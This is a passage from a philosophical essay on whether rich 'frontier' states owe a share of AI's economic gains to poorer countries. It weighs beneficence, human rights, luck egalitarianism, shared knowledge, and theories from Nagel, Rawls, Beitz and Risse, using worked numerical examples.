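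The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Singer's demand to cover governments, corporations and foundations as well as rich individuals, and Singer himself thought that rich countries' governments should give many times more than they did. The best reason for including governments is that A's citizens have the duty anyway, and even the pension manager may use the fund to pay a bill that the pensioners owe. A tax also meets the duty better than 100 million separate donations, because nobody has to wonder whether the others will pay their £5. And A's government can do things that no private donor can, such as changing an export rule. It also has duties to its own poor, but a country with an average income of $100,000 can afford both.

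Companies also have investors to answer to, but they can sometimes do enormous good while giving up very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The forceps could have saved women and babies who died during that time. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent royalty-free. The design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. If A's companies discover a cure for drug-resistant tuberculosis, they will have much the same choice.

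### How much the duty demands

The strong version requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer accepts that this would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. Critics object that he has turned a heroic ideal into a duty. He replies that most people are fairly selfish, so it is unsurprising that few of us do everything we ought to.

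Whether the duty is too demanding for a country depends on how many people need help and how many others are helping. Raising everyone in C from $800 to B's $6,000 would cost A $260 billion a year, which is 2.6% of its $10 trillion national income and less than a third of its gains from AI. Since Singer's principle covers only preventing bad things, the duty would probably end long before A's people felt poor.

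But the real world has far more poor people than C does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a World Bank estimate that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, which is about 800 million people. If they were all as poor as the people of C, and A alone tried to do the same for them, it would have to spend over $4 trillion a year, more than 40% of its income. Singer points out that a country giving away 40% of its national product might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had stopped at 25%.

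The philosopher Liam Murphy would limit the duty to a fair share. He holds that each of us must give what would be best if everyone did their part, and need not give more because others refuse. Suppose A and an equally rich frontier state could split the $260 billion for C, but the other state pays nothing. Murphy would require $130 billion from A, while Singer would require the full amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Murphy's limit intuitively attractive but doubts that it would do much to increase international aid. It is unfair for A to pay double, but its complaint is against the other frontier state. If A paid only its share, the people of C would go without the other half, though they did nothing to cause the shortfall.

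Singer later suggested that it might be wiser to ask the public for less than he thinks they owe, perhaps 10% of income, because a standard that looks impossible may discourage people from giving anything. A tenth of A's gains from AI would be $90 billion, or $1,800 for each person in C.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to avoid this dispute. They note that act consequentialism, the theory that we must always do whatever has the best overall results, would directly support sharing the benefits of AI. But many people reject that theory, partly because it demands so much, so they rely only on the weaker principle that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. People with quite different moral views can accept this principle, and it is enough for their argument if those who control an advanced technology can often spread its benefits with little sacrifice.

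Their principle requires less sacrifice than Singer's strong version, but it covers promoting good as well as preventing harm, so it still applies when there are no more bad things to prevent and Singer's duty has ended. If A could let universities in B use its best research models for almost nothing, A ought to do so even if nobody in B were hungry or ill.

The uncapped duty is plausible for extraordinarily good things, such as ten more years of healthy life, but much less so for ordinary comforts. A passer-by who could give a healthy stranger a delightful afternoon just by muddying their own shoes would be kind to do it, but would hardly be wrong to walk on.

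Advanced AI is also very expensive to build, so sharing it may not seem a minor sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge a sacrifice relative to the good it makes possible, and that widely shared AI could do vast good. This reply makes the weak principle too demanding. If a large enough benefit makes any sacrifice minor, a developer might have to bankrupt itself, and the principle would require about as much as Singer's strong one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Richard Miller, think the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters, and say that the question needs more work.

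They could give a better answer by separating the cost of building AI from the cost of sharing it. A developer that gives people in C free access loses only the cost of running the service and whatever they would otherwise have paid, which is not much for people who live on $800 a year. Free access for B would cost more, since B's firms would otherwise pay for the service. Investors who expected a developer to give its product away everywhere might also never fund it. Under the weak principle, the case for sharing with C is therefore strong, while the case for sharing with B is less certain.

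### What great wealth adds

The richer A becomes, the less it gives up by helping. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy so large that 5% of its output would provide everyone with $40,000 a year, as well as excellent healthcare and much else. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, so no tax could have paid for it. For $304 trillion to be 5% of output, the economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017.

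That is about six doublings. Over the past century output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take more than two hundred years. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks that output could double every year or even every month once machines can do what people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible future with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person, though it warns that nothing guarantees that people will share such abundance.

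Bostrom and colleagues then consider a single state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether this state gives 0.1% or nothing makes an enormous difference, while the same choice by a poor state makes little. Raising the rich state's contribution from 0.1% to 1% or 10% might matter much less than giving the first 0.1%. The table applies this to A and C, first at A's present income and then at 200 times that income.

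| Share of A's income given to C | Income per person in C, A as it is now | Income per person in C, A 200 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800 | $800 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $40,800 |
| 1% | $2,800 | $400,800 |
| 10% | $20,800 | $4,000,800 |

At A's present income, each step up the scale would do C a lot of good. If A were 200 times richer, the first 0.1% would end poverty in C, and most of the rest would go on luxuries. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a world like this, people's average generosity matters less than whether those in control have any generosity at all. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, and they want a guaranteed floor well above zero.

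The argument makes it much harder to excuse giving nothing, but it does not make giving likely. Pogge estimated that ending severe poverty was already cheap in 2001, yet rich countries did not do it. Barry (1980), in *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, noted that American foreign aid had fallen below 0.2% of national product. American politicians had defended aid almost entirely as serving the national interest. Scandinavia and the Netherlands, where people talked about aid more as a moral obligation, had increased theirs. Moral arguments may persuade voters, or more generous countries may just prefer them, but either way wealth does not explain the difference in aid.

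### No need to prove harm

The main attraction of beneficence is that A's parliament could act without having to settle much first. Nobody would have to show that A's companies caused a particular loss, that they were at fault, or that C would be richer under some other set of rules. Parliament would not need to choose a baseline, which Risse and Pogge disagreed about, and country C would not be left out.

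To help effectively, A still has to find out whether C's people would gain most from cash, clinics or an AI tutor. This is often difficult, but A can learn by trying something, measuring the results and changing course, which isn't possible when the question is who made C poor.

A more serious worry is that calling a payment "aid" may hide a wrong. Barry asks how much credit someone deserves for stealing your bicycle and then selling it back to you at a fair price. Similarly, if A has helped to keep C poor and then sends it free software, A's citizens may congratulate themselves on their generosity and leave the rules that harm C in place. A can be generous only with what is rightfully its own. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas to show that his conclusion is an old one, but Aquinas goes beyond beneficence by holding that whatever a man has in excess is owed to the poor by natural right. Aquinas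 also quotes Ambrose's remark that the bread you withhold belongs to the hungry. On that view, a rich man who gives them bread is returning what was already theirs.

A could avoid this by never treating aid as a way to settle a debt. It may owe compensation to B and help to C, and providing one would not cancel its duty to provide the other.

Consequentialists take the more radical view that the distinction between harming and failing to help doesn't matter in itself. The child in the pond dies whether a man pushes her in or stands and watches. Likewise, if A could feed the hungry people of C, it hardly matters whether A caused their hunger. Consequentialists can still support making polluters and careless developers pay for damage, because this encourages them to take care, but they see compensation as a useful practice and not as a debt that matters in itself.

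This is hard to accept because of what it would permit. Suppose that A refuses to spend its own money but could take $300 from each person in B and give it to C. Incomes in B would fall by 5% and incomes in C would rise by more than a third, so the total good would presumably increase. A consequentialist would have to approve unless there were bad side effects. Yet the people of B could fairly object that A was robbing them to perform its own duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers recognise both a duty to help and a duty not to harm, but keep the two apart. Harming people does seem worse than failing to help them, but it also seems wrong not to help when helping requires little sacrifice. The case for helping C depends only on the second claim.

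### Conditions, dependence and binding promises

A giver who acts from beneficence has some reason to attach conditions. As Barry explains, the purpose of humanitarian aid is to relieve suffering, so a transfer that relieves nobody has failed. Donors therefore like to send goods instead of cash, or to specify how the recipient may use the money. When a transfer is owed as a matter of justice, the payer can't withhold it because the recipient will use it badly. An employer can't keep a man's wages because the man spends them on drink while his family goes hungry, though other people may have good reason to step in.

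Some conditions are meant to make the help work, as when A insists that a grant for clinics goes to clinics. Others are meant to change the recipient's policy on something else. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body could offer countries access to safe AI technology as an incentive to join agreements on stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Such agreements might make everyone safer. But if A withholds a tuberculosis diagnostic from C until C's government signs, it is using sick people who have no say in the matter to put pressure on that government. Beneficence cannot justify this unless the agreement prevents something worse.

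The giver can also choose what to fund and can stop giving. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health, pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, reports that the money will go towards training models on local languages, improving health and education, and advising small farmers. At the time, the United States was cutting its foreign aid. The foundation's projects may be excellent, but the foundation chose them, and the people who lost American aid had no vote in the elections that led to the cuts.

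AI could make recipients unusually dependent. Suppose clinics in C use a free diagnostic model that runs on A's servers, and after ten years C has stopped training doctors to do the same work. If A then cuts off access during a trade dispute, patients may be worse off than if A had never offered the model. They might even have a claim to compensation, because A encouraged them to rely on it.

Singer considered a similar objection, that saving people from famine only postpones starvation while the population keeps growing. He replied that anyone who believes this should support population control rather than do nothing. Similarly, the risk of dependence is a reason for A to supply a model that C can run on its own machines and to pay for training doctors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that technology can sometimes avoid the conditions and distortions that come with foreign aid. Their example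 is the telephone, which has helped people in low-income countries earn a living and get information. But unlike a phone, which belongs to its user, a model on somebody else's server is available only as long as the owner allows.

A duty that leaves A free to choose whom to help also gives no one in C a definite claim. But A can give them one by law. Some countries already enforce a duty of beneficence by punishing people who could have rescued a stranger at little risk to themselves but didn't. Poor people in rich countries once relied largely on charity, and many now have a legal right to support. Barry observes that welfare states and redistributive taxes developed over about a century, as governments became able to run them and people changed their minds about what governments were for. He sees no reason why the same should not happen between countries over decades or even centuries.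 Barry was defending transfers that he thought justice required, but a parliament can create the same legal right because it wants to help.

A might sign a treaty promising $200 a year to every person in C, which would cost A 0.1% of its income. Once A has made the promise, the people of C have a claim to the money even though A did them no wrong. Developers could make similar promises before they know who will become rich. The proposed Windfall Clause, for example, would have them promise part of any extreme profits.

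Such promises are weaker abroad than at home. A pensioner in A can vote against a government that cuts her pension, but nobody in C can vote in A's elections, and no court could easily make A pay. C would be safer if A gave it something whose value doesn't depend on further votes in A, such as shares in A's AI companies, held by a fund that C's people own. A could still seize the shares, but it would be taking C's property, so C's complaint would no longer depend on beneficence.

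## Fair shares without harm, and where theories of global justice stop fitting

If A signs a treaty, or hands over shares in its AI companies, the people of C gain a claim they did not have before. On a fair-share view, they already had a claim, and A is only recognising it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give four arguments for such a claim besides their argument from beneficence. They regard none of the four as decisive, since some leave out part of the world's population and others hold only under certain conditions. But they think the arguments together give everyone a claim to something significant.

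### Human rights

Everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, healthcare, schooling and shelter. People therefore have a claim to benefit from a technology if they cannot get these things without it, or if it is the best feasible way to provide them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh keep their list of rights short, leaving out disputed ones such as the right to paid holidays. They also point to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this provision because they thought countries could not develop without access to science. The same article protects the material interests of authors, so it does not settle how much a developer may keep.

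This claim covers only people whose rights are unmet, and it ends when they are met. Most people in C would have such a claim, as would some people in B, but a dentist in Zurich would not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for human rights, but they reply that what counts as a decent minimum depends on the technology of the time. A hundred years ago nobody had a right to antibiotics, because there were none. If AI provides much better medicine and teaching cheaply, people may come to have a right to them. The claim would still be capped, though the cap would rise as technology improves.

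Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that C's government is responsible first for its people's human rights, but if it fails, the responsibility passes to whoever can help. They also consider the view that everyone has these duties directly. The duties would then be imperfect, and a developer should do its fair share and sometimes make up for others who do nothing. This is convincing when people are ill and A has the medicine. But it also means that C's rulers could spend their revenue on palaces and leave the clinics to A, so A would have good reason to deal directly with the clinics rather than with C's treasury.

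### Place of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, as this child is, and that those with better luck have some responsibility to put it right. Since access to AI will probably affect people's prospects a great deal, sharing its benefits is one way to do so. Like the argument from beneficence, this one doesn't depend on what made C poor.

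Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that this argument applies to everyone and has no cap. Both points need some qualification. It is hard to see what someone lucky enough to be born into a comfortable family in A could claim. And if everyone's prospects became equal, no one would have a complaint. But the claim does not end once people have enough. If people in B earned $60,000 and people in A earned $1 million, luck egalitarians would still think that B's children had worse luck.

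The main objection is that an unfair situation need not be anybody's responsibility. If it rains on one couple's wedding and not on another's, the dry couple don't owe the wet couple anything. Robert Nozick and other libertarians would similarly deny that luck of birthplace creates a duty, at least one that others may enforce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life, so we have weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes. This reply is rather weak, because we can have a reason to prefer an outcome without owing it to anyone. They could add that birthplace is not much like rain. A nurse in C earns a fraction of what she would earn in A partly because A will not let her move there. But that argument depends on A's conduct as well as on luck.

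### Shared knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from knowledge has two versions. The first is about what developers inherit. Modern AI relies on Leibniz's binary arithmetic and George Boole's logic, and science progresses because people who draw on the common stock of knowledge also add to it. Developers should therefore give something back. If publishing their methods would be dangerous, they can instead provide useful services or spend some of their profits on health and education. The second version is that people alive today, such as miners and teachers, should get something back for their contribution.

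Neither version has a cap, but they may not cover everyone. A fisherman on a remote island has probably contributed very little to AI, and a two-year-old has contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could trace all the contributions, so the best practical policy is to let everyone benefit. For children, they appeal to the inherited stock of knowledge and the need to maintain it. They also suggest that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, in which case the fisherman is owed a return on the minerals in AI chips.

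Nozick doubted that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. He imagined that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns providing a day of music and talk, which you have enjoyed from your window. He thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do much more than listen, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. If you had recorded the neighbours' broadcasts and sold the recordings, they would have a much better case against you.

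But a baker also makes money from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and hardly anyone thinks he owes the world a share of his income. Developers, like bakers, already pay wages, taxes and suppliers. One difference is the size of the gains. Another is that AI may put people out of work whose own work helped to train it, such as translators, whereas bakers don't put wheat farmers out of work.

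A developer might answer that whoever makes something is entitled to keep it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that exclusive ownership obliges everyone else to leave the thing alone, and that it is hard to explain how one company's work could oblige the whole world to do so.

### The world economy

Many philosophers think that a country's main institutions must distribute wealth and opportunity fairly, because people have to live under them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is similar in the relevant ways. It involves cooperation on a huge scale, has rules that states and international bodies enforce, and profoundly affects people who never chose to take part. It therefore has to meet some standard of fairness, and it very probably does not, since about 650 million people go hungry. Those who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to put it right, partly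 by sharing AI.

The claim covers almost everyone, because almost everyone lives under the rules of the world economy. If justice requires equality between people in different countries, the claim lasts as long as the inequality, but if it requires only a decent minimum, the claim ends once people have that minimum. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid choosing a standard by noting that today's economy fails even the less demanding ones. This shows that A owes C something, but not that A owes anything to people in B who already have a decent minimum.

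It is less clear why the remedy for unfair trade rules should be AI rather than fairer trade rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology companies benefit from the present system and have the power to help, and that technology affects living standards more than most other things do. If governments will not reform the rules, those who can help in other ways should do so. That is a reasonable second best, but A's government could reform the rules.

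### What people can do with AI

An AI tutor is no use to a girl in C whose home has no electricity, or whose language the model handles badly. She may be no better off than before, even if A has spent a lot of money on her. Cases like this led Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to develop the capabilities approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be, not by their income. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play, and control over one's environment, and argues that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each.

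Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply this approach to AI. They argue that AI puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people in low- and middle-income countries, many of whom are already near or below the thresholds. Mining for the minerals in computers damages farmland and fish stocks. Companies pay workers in poor countries low wages to label disturbing material, and the trauma can harm their health and relationships. Surveillance systems make it harder to move about freely. Sahebi and Formosa also use Nussbaum's global principles, under which rich countries should give a substantial part of their national product to poorer ones. Their proposals include having developers assess the effects of important systems on people's capabilities before deployment, and investment in AI for neglected languages.

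Much of this argument is about harm. A farmer whose water a mine has poisoned has an ordinary claim to compensation, and Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that mining also supplies the makers of smartphones and fridges. "Downward pressure" is also not a measure of how many people have fallen below a threshold, or of how many AI has lifted above one through better medical advice. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015, thirty times what those countries received in aid. But the estimate values poor countries' labour and materials at rich countries' prices, and part of the disagreement is whether paying less than those prices is unjust.

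The thresholds are more useful than the claims about pressure. If justice requires that everyone reach them, the girl in C has a claim whether or not AI has harmed her, and A does not satisfy that claim just by making a tutor free. Like a claim based on human rights, hers ends when she reaches the thresholds.

### Justice within states: Nagel and Rawls

The philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees that birthplace is a matter of luck, but he does not think luck alone gives anyone a claim of justice. In a passage quoted in the Mises Review, he writes that being born in a poor country is as arbitrary as being born into a poor family in a rich one. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), however, Nagel argues that full distributive justice applies only among people who live under the same sovereign. A state forces its citizens, in their own name, to obey laws about property, wages and taxes, so it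 owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. No world government makes laws in everyone's name, so nobody owes foreigners that kind of justification.

Nagel still thinks that we have humanitarian duties to everyone. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that these are duties to meet basic needs, so they depend on whether people fall below a threshold, not on how much richer others are. On this view, A must help hungry people in C but need not share its gains from AI with people in B who have enough, however rich A becomes.

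The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) gives an example that supports Nagel. Suppose the world is perfectly just, and then Atlantis rises from the sea. Its people own diamonds that make them much richer than the average person elsewhere. It would be odd to say that the world has become unjust overnight and that the Atlanteans must hand over their diamonds. Simon Caney gives an example that supports the opposite view. Two societies know of each other but have no contact, and one is prosperous while the other is extremely poor. A person in one has the same talents and needs as a person in the other, and works equally hard. Caney thinks it is plainly unfair for one of them to have so much more. The two reactions may be compatible, because nobody in the first example is poor. If so, they support a decent minimum for everyone rather than equality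 between countries, which is close to Nagel's view.

John Rawls reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Within a state, he accepted the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he did not extend it to the world. He argued there that well-ordered societies (roughly, those with just or at least decent institutions) have a duty to assist "burdened" societies, which lack the traditions, skills or resources to become well ordered. This duty may require more advice than money, and it ends once the burdened societies have become well ordered, even if they are still much poorer than the countries that helped them.

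Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. Japan became rich with few natural resources, while Argentina has plenty and has often struggled. He imagined two countries that start equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, and the other prefers a more leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls saw no reason for it to pay the second, because both had chosen freely. If B is already well ordered, it is owed nothing under Rawls's duty of assistance, whatever AI does to its exports.

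He did allow one exception. Inequality between countries is unjust if it damages relations between them, for example by preventing a poor country from negotiating as an equal.

### Justice across borders: Beitz and Risse

Charles Beitz thought that Rawls should have applied his own theory to the whole world. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that trade and investment had made the world a single scheme of cooperation. If so, people behind the veil should not know their nationality either, and they would choose a difference principle for everyone. A could then keep its gains from AI only to the extent that this helped the people of C more than any alternative would. It might keep enough to encourage its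 developers to keep inventing, but probably not most of the $900 billion.

Brian Barry objected that trade is not cooperation of the right kind. People have exchanged pots and weapons since prehistoric times, and nobody thinks that the spice trade made Europe and Asia a single society. Barry is surely right that buying something from a person does not entitle them to an equal share of your wealth. But spice merchants did not live under a common patent law or a body like the WTO. (Aaron James's theory of fair trade starts from trade itself and asks what its participants owe one another.)

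Risse criticised Pogge's claim that the global order harms the poor, but he thinks some duties of justice cross borders. In an interview with Marshall, *Global Justice, Trade and Philosophy ... and Nietzsche Too*, he describes a "ground of justice" as a feature of a population that makes principles of distributive justice apply within it. He recognises five grounds: membership of a state, common humanity, humanity's ownership of the earth, membership of the global order, and being subject to the rules of world trade. According to a review of his book *On Global Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Risse holds that justice demands economic equality within states but not between them.

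Under Risse's theory, people in C would presumably have a claim to a basic minimum, people in B would have a claim to fair trade rules, and everyone would have a claim connected with natural resources. None of them could demand the same income as people in A. This is a sensible compromise between Nagel and Beitz, and it still works if one of the grounds turns out not to apply. But it gives no simple rule for dividing A's money when the grounds support different recipients.

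### If A no longer needs B's workers

Nagel, Rawls and Beitz did not design their theories for a world with transformative AI, so we mostly have to infer how they apply to it. Most of these theories assume that people in different countries can be useful to one another, and AI might change that. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites economic models in which, once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. If a machine could do a clerk's daily work for 50 cents, nobody in A would pay a clerk in B more than that.

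Theories that base morality on mutual advantage would fail in this case. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral rules are terms rational people would accept because everyone gains by cooperating. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) argues that AI able to work on its own would disrupt this theory by removing the reasons to cooperate that depend on labour. A would still have some reason to deal with B if B had useful minerals or could cause trouble. But a peaceful country with nothing to sell would have nothing to bargain with.

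Beitz's 1979 argument also gets weaker, though it does not fail completely, because B might still buy software from A and live under trade rules that A helped to write. But B's workers can't have a claim only because they belong to a scheme of cooperation, since they would then lose it when they lose their jobs, which is when they most need it.

One way to repair the argument is to count past contributions. A partner who helps build a firm keeps her share when she retires. Similarly, if the work of B's clerks and writers helped train A's models, they could keep their claim even if A never hired them again. This does little for C, which contributed less, and does not obviously help children born after people's work stopped mattering.

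Beitz himself found a more thorough fix in 1983. He decided that his conclusion depended on people everywhere having what Rawls called the two moral powers, rather than on cooperation. One is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. The other is a sense of justice, which *Artificial Persons* (2026), quoting Rawls, describes as the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. An unemployed clerk has both, so the claim survives. But this change also brings Beitz close to Caney, and he then has to explain why the Atlanteans may keep their diamonds.

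Nussbaum raised a similar problem with social contract theories, arguing that they imagine an agreement among people of roughly equal ability who can all benefit one another, and so leave out people with severe disabilities. With transformative AI, these theories could leave out whole countries in the same way. The capabilities approach, human rights theories and luck egalitarianism avoid this problem because none of them makes a person's claim depend on being useful.

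### Countries that are shut out

Suppose A stops selling chips and AI services to C. Nagel thinks duties of justice arise only when a state both coerces people and claims to act in their name, and A neither governs C's people nor claims to act for them. He says much the same about immigration law, which a state enforces against foreigners but not in their name. So he would presumably hold that A's ban raises no question of distributive justice, although A must still meet basic needs in C. One objection is that a state could then avoid duties of justice to foreigners by coercing them without claiming to represent them.

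Other philosophers think coercion is enough, even if the coercer doesn't claim to represent the people it coerces. Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce the people they keep out. Export controls might likewise coerce the people of C, but the case is weaker because A mostly threatens its own exporters, whereas a border guard threatens the migrant. C's hospitals just find that nobody will sell to them. The case is stronger if A also punishes companies in other countries for supplying C.

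Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that the WTO has real power over people because a country that rejects its rules loses access to world markets, which no country can do without. Their argument applies when a frontier state, A, tells B to adopt A's rules on data or lose A's AI services, but not when A refuses to deal with C on any terms, because then there is nothing C has to obey. A theory based on coercion therefore gives B a stronger claim than C, even though C may well be worse off.

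Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, offers ideas that could help repair these theories, although he discusses justice within a society, not between countries. He draws on Rawls for two reasons to hold AI systems to principles of justice. First, some systems have a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances, for example by deciding who gets a loan or welfare payments. Second, principles of justice are needed to guard against the combined effect of many individually harmless choices, which can leave some people so badly off that they must accept whatever the rich offer.

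Both reasons could apply between countries. If B's banks and welfare offices run on A's models, A's developers have a lot of power over life in B. Lacking AI that everyone else has could affect people's prospects in C more than most laws do. The idea of combined effects is especially useful because it applies even when nobody has acted wrongly, as when a thousand companies might each have a good reason not to build a data centre in C. But almost any important decision in a rich country affects somebody abroad, so this repair needs some threshold for how large the effect must be.

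Republican theories, which are about freedom from other people's arbitrary power, offer another repair, but mainly for B. A slave whose master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, if A can switch off the models that B's hospitals use, B has a complaint even if A never does it. B's diplomats may already be careful about what they say to A for this reason. C has no service for A to switch off, so a republican would have to argue that A dominates C because it can dictate the terms on which C may ever get one.

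### Computing power and national wealth

Rawls's view of national wealth was controversial even before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists also point to geography and resources, among other factors, and disagree about how much each matters. Still, Rawls had a good case while most income came from work. A country with honest courts and good schools could usually find something its people did well and the rest of the world wanted. If income comes mainly from owning computers and the models that run on them, good schools may not help much. If B had a twin with equally good institutions, but a chip factory happened to open only in the twin in 1990, the twin could end up many times richer, although neither country had made a better choice about how to live.

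Rawls could reply that countries can buy shares and computers. Suppose B saves a tenth of its national income, $30 billion a year, and invests it in AI companies that return 10% a year. After five years it will have put aside $150 billion, which brings in $15 billion a year, the same amount it lost in exports. A thrifty country could therefore still recover through its own efforts, while a badly governed one might waste the chance, so on this account political culture still matters a great deal.

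The reply works better for B than for C. Saving at the same rate would bring C only $4 billion a year, and people who live on $2.20 a day can hardly spare a tenth of it. Even in B, saving this much would cost people $600 a year each, on top of the $300 they have lost. The reply also assumes that A lets foreigners buy the shares and the computers. If A restricts sales, it can't reasonably tell B that B's poverty results from B's own choices.

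Even if Rawls was wrong about the causes of wealth, his duty of assistance would not become a duty to share equally, because he also limited it on the ground that countries, unlike citizens, do not belong to a single political society. But being wrong about the causes would undermine his argument that paying poorer countries disrespects their decisions. The simplest repair is to keep his target and reconsider what reaching it requires. Rawls already included a lack of "material and technological resources" among the things that can make a society burdened. If a country can't run a tax office or protect its power grid without advanced AI, A's duty includes making sure it has some.

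Rawls's exception for damaged relations between countries may matter even more. A country that depends on A for medicine, defence and most of its income can hardly negotiate a treaty with A as an equal. By his standard, that inequality would be unjust even if every country were well ordered and nobody were hungry.

### Equal or unequal shares

If contributing to knowledge earns people a share of AI's gains, it seems natural that those who contributed more should get more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow for this but do not insist on it. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with stronger claims should get more than people with weaker ones, but that those with weaker claims should still get something.

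Suppose A shares a tenth of its annual gains, $90 billion, among all 200 million people in the three countries. Nobody can measure everyone's contribution to AI, so the table uses income as a rough stand-in.

| How to divide $90 billion | Each person in A | Each person in B | Each person in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $450 | $450 | $450 |
| In proportion to contribution | $870 | $52 | $7 |
| Half of it each way | $660 | $251 | $228 |

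If A divides the money by contribution, the people of C get $7 each. This satisfies Broome's requirement that weaker claims receive something, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the argument from shared knowledge would help the poor. Income is also a biased measure of contribution. A schoolteacher in C may have taught an engineer who now designs chips in A, and her salary reflects what C could afford to pay rather than what her teaching was worth.

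Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's distinction between inherited knowledge and present contributions suggests a compromise, though they do not propose it. Nobody alive invented binary arithmetic, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. It therefore seems fair to divide the part of AI's value that comes from inherited knowledge equally, and to divide only the rest by contribution. The last row of the table assumes that each part is half.

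There is no way to find out whether half is right. Measuring a contribution by how much less AI would be worth without it doesn't help, because there would be no modern AI at all without Boole's logic, or without the factories that make the chips. By that measure, each of them is responsible for the entire $900 billion. The people of C can say that A's companies would have had nothing to build on without the common inheritance, and the companies can say that the inheritance was there for centuries and nobody else turned it into AI. Both are correct, so they will have to divide the money on some basis other than contribution.

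## Which countries stand to gain and lose

Unlike a fair share, compensation requires a loss. Country B, which loses $15 billion a year, is hypothetical, but economists have explained how AI could make real countries worse off too. The losses researchers have measured so far are much smaller and fall on particular groups of workers, often in industries that are still growing.

### Three ways AI could make a country poorer

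Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could impoverish whole countries. Developing countries mostly have cheap labour and raw materials to sell. If AI reduces the rest of the world's need for either, its price will fall, and a country that depends on selling it may end up poorer even though the world as a whole is richer.

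Suppose a company in a rich country buys labour-intensive goods or services from abroad and combines them with its own equipment, and new software lets the equipment take over some of the tasks. The company now needs less labour per unit, which pushes down the price of labour. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the displacement effect. But the software also lets the company produce more, which raises its demand for all its inputs, including labour (the productivity effect). The exporting country loses if the displacement effect is stronger.

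In the model, output equals K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the amount of capital (machines, software and advanced skills) and L is the amount of ordinary labour. In a competitive market, owners of capital receive a share α of income and workers receive the rest. Technology that shifts tasks from people to machines raises α.

Suppose country A's companies use labour from country B and equipment owned by people in A to produce goods worth $120 billion a year. The workers and the equipment owners each get half. A new AI system then raises output to $150 billion with the same labour and equipment, but labour's share falls to 30%.

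| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $120 billion | $150 billion | +$30 billion |
| Income of B's workers | $60 billion | $45 billion | −$15 billion |
| Income of owners in A | $60 billion | $105 billion | +$45 billion |

B's people work as many hours as before, but each hour earns a quarter less, while the food and fuel they import cost the same. B's terms of trade have got worse, and it has lost $300 a head although the world produces more. A third of the owners' extra $45 billion is money that B used to earn. (The rest of A's $900 billion comes from other uses of AI.)

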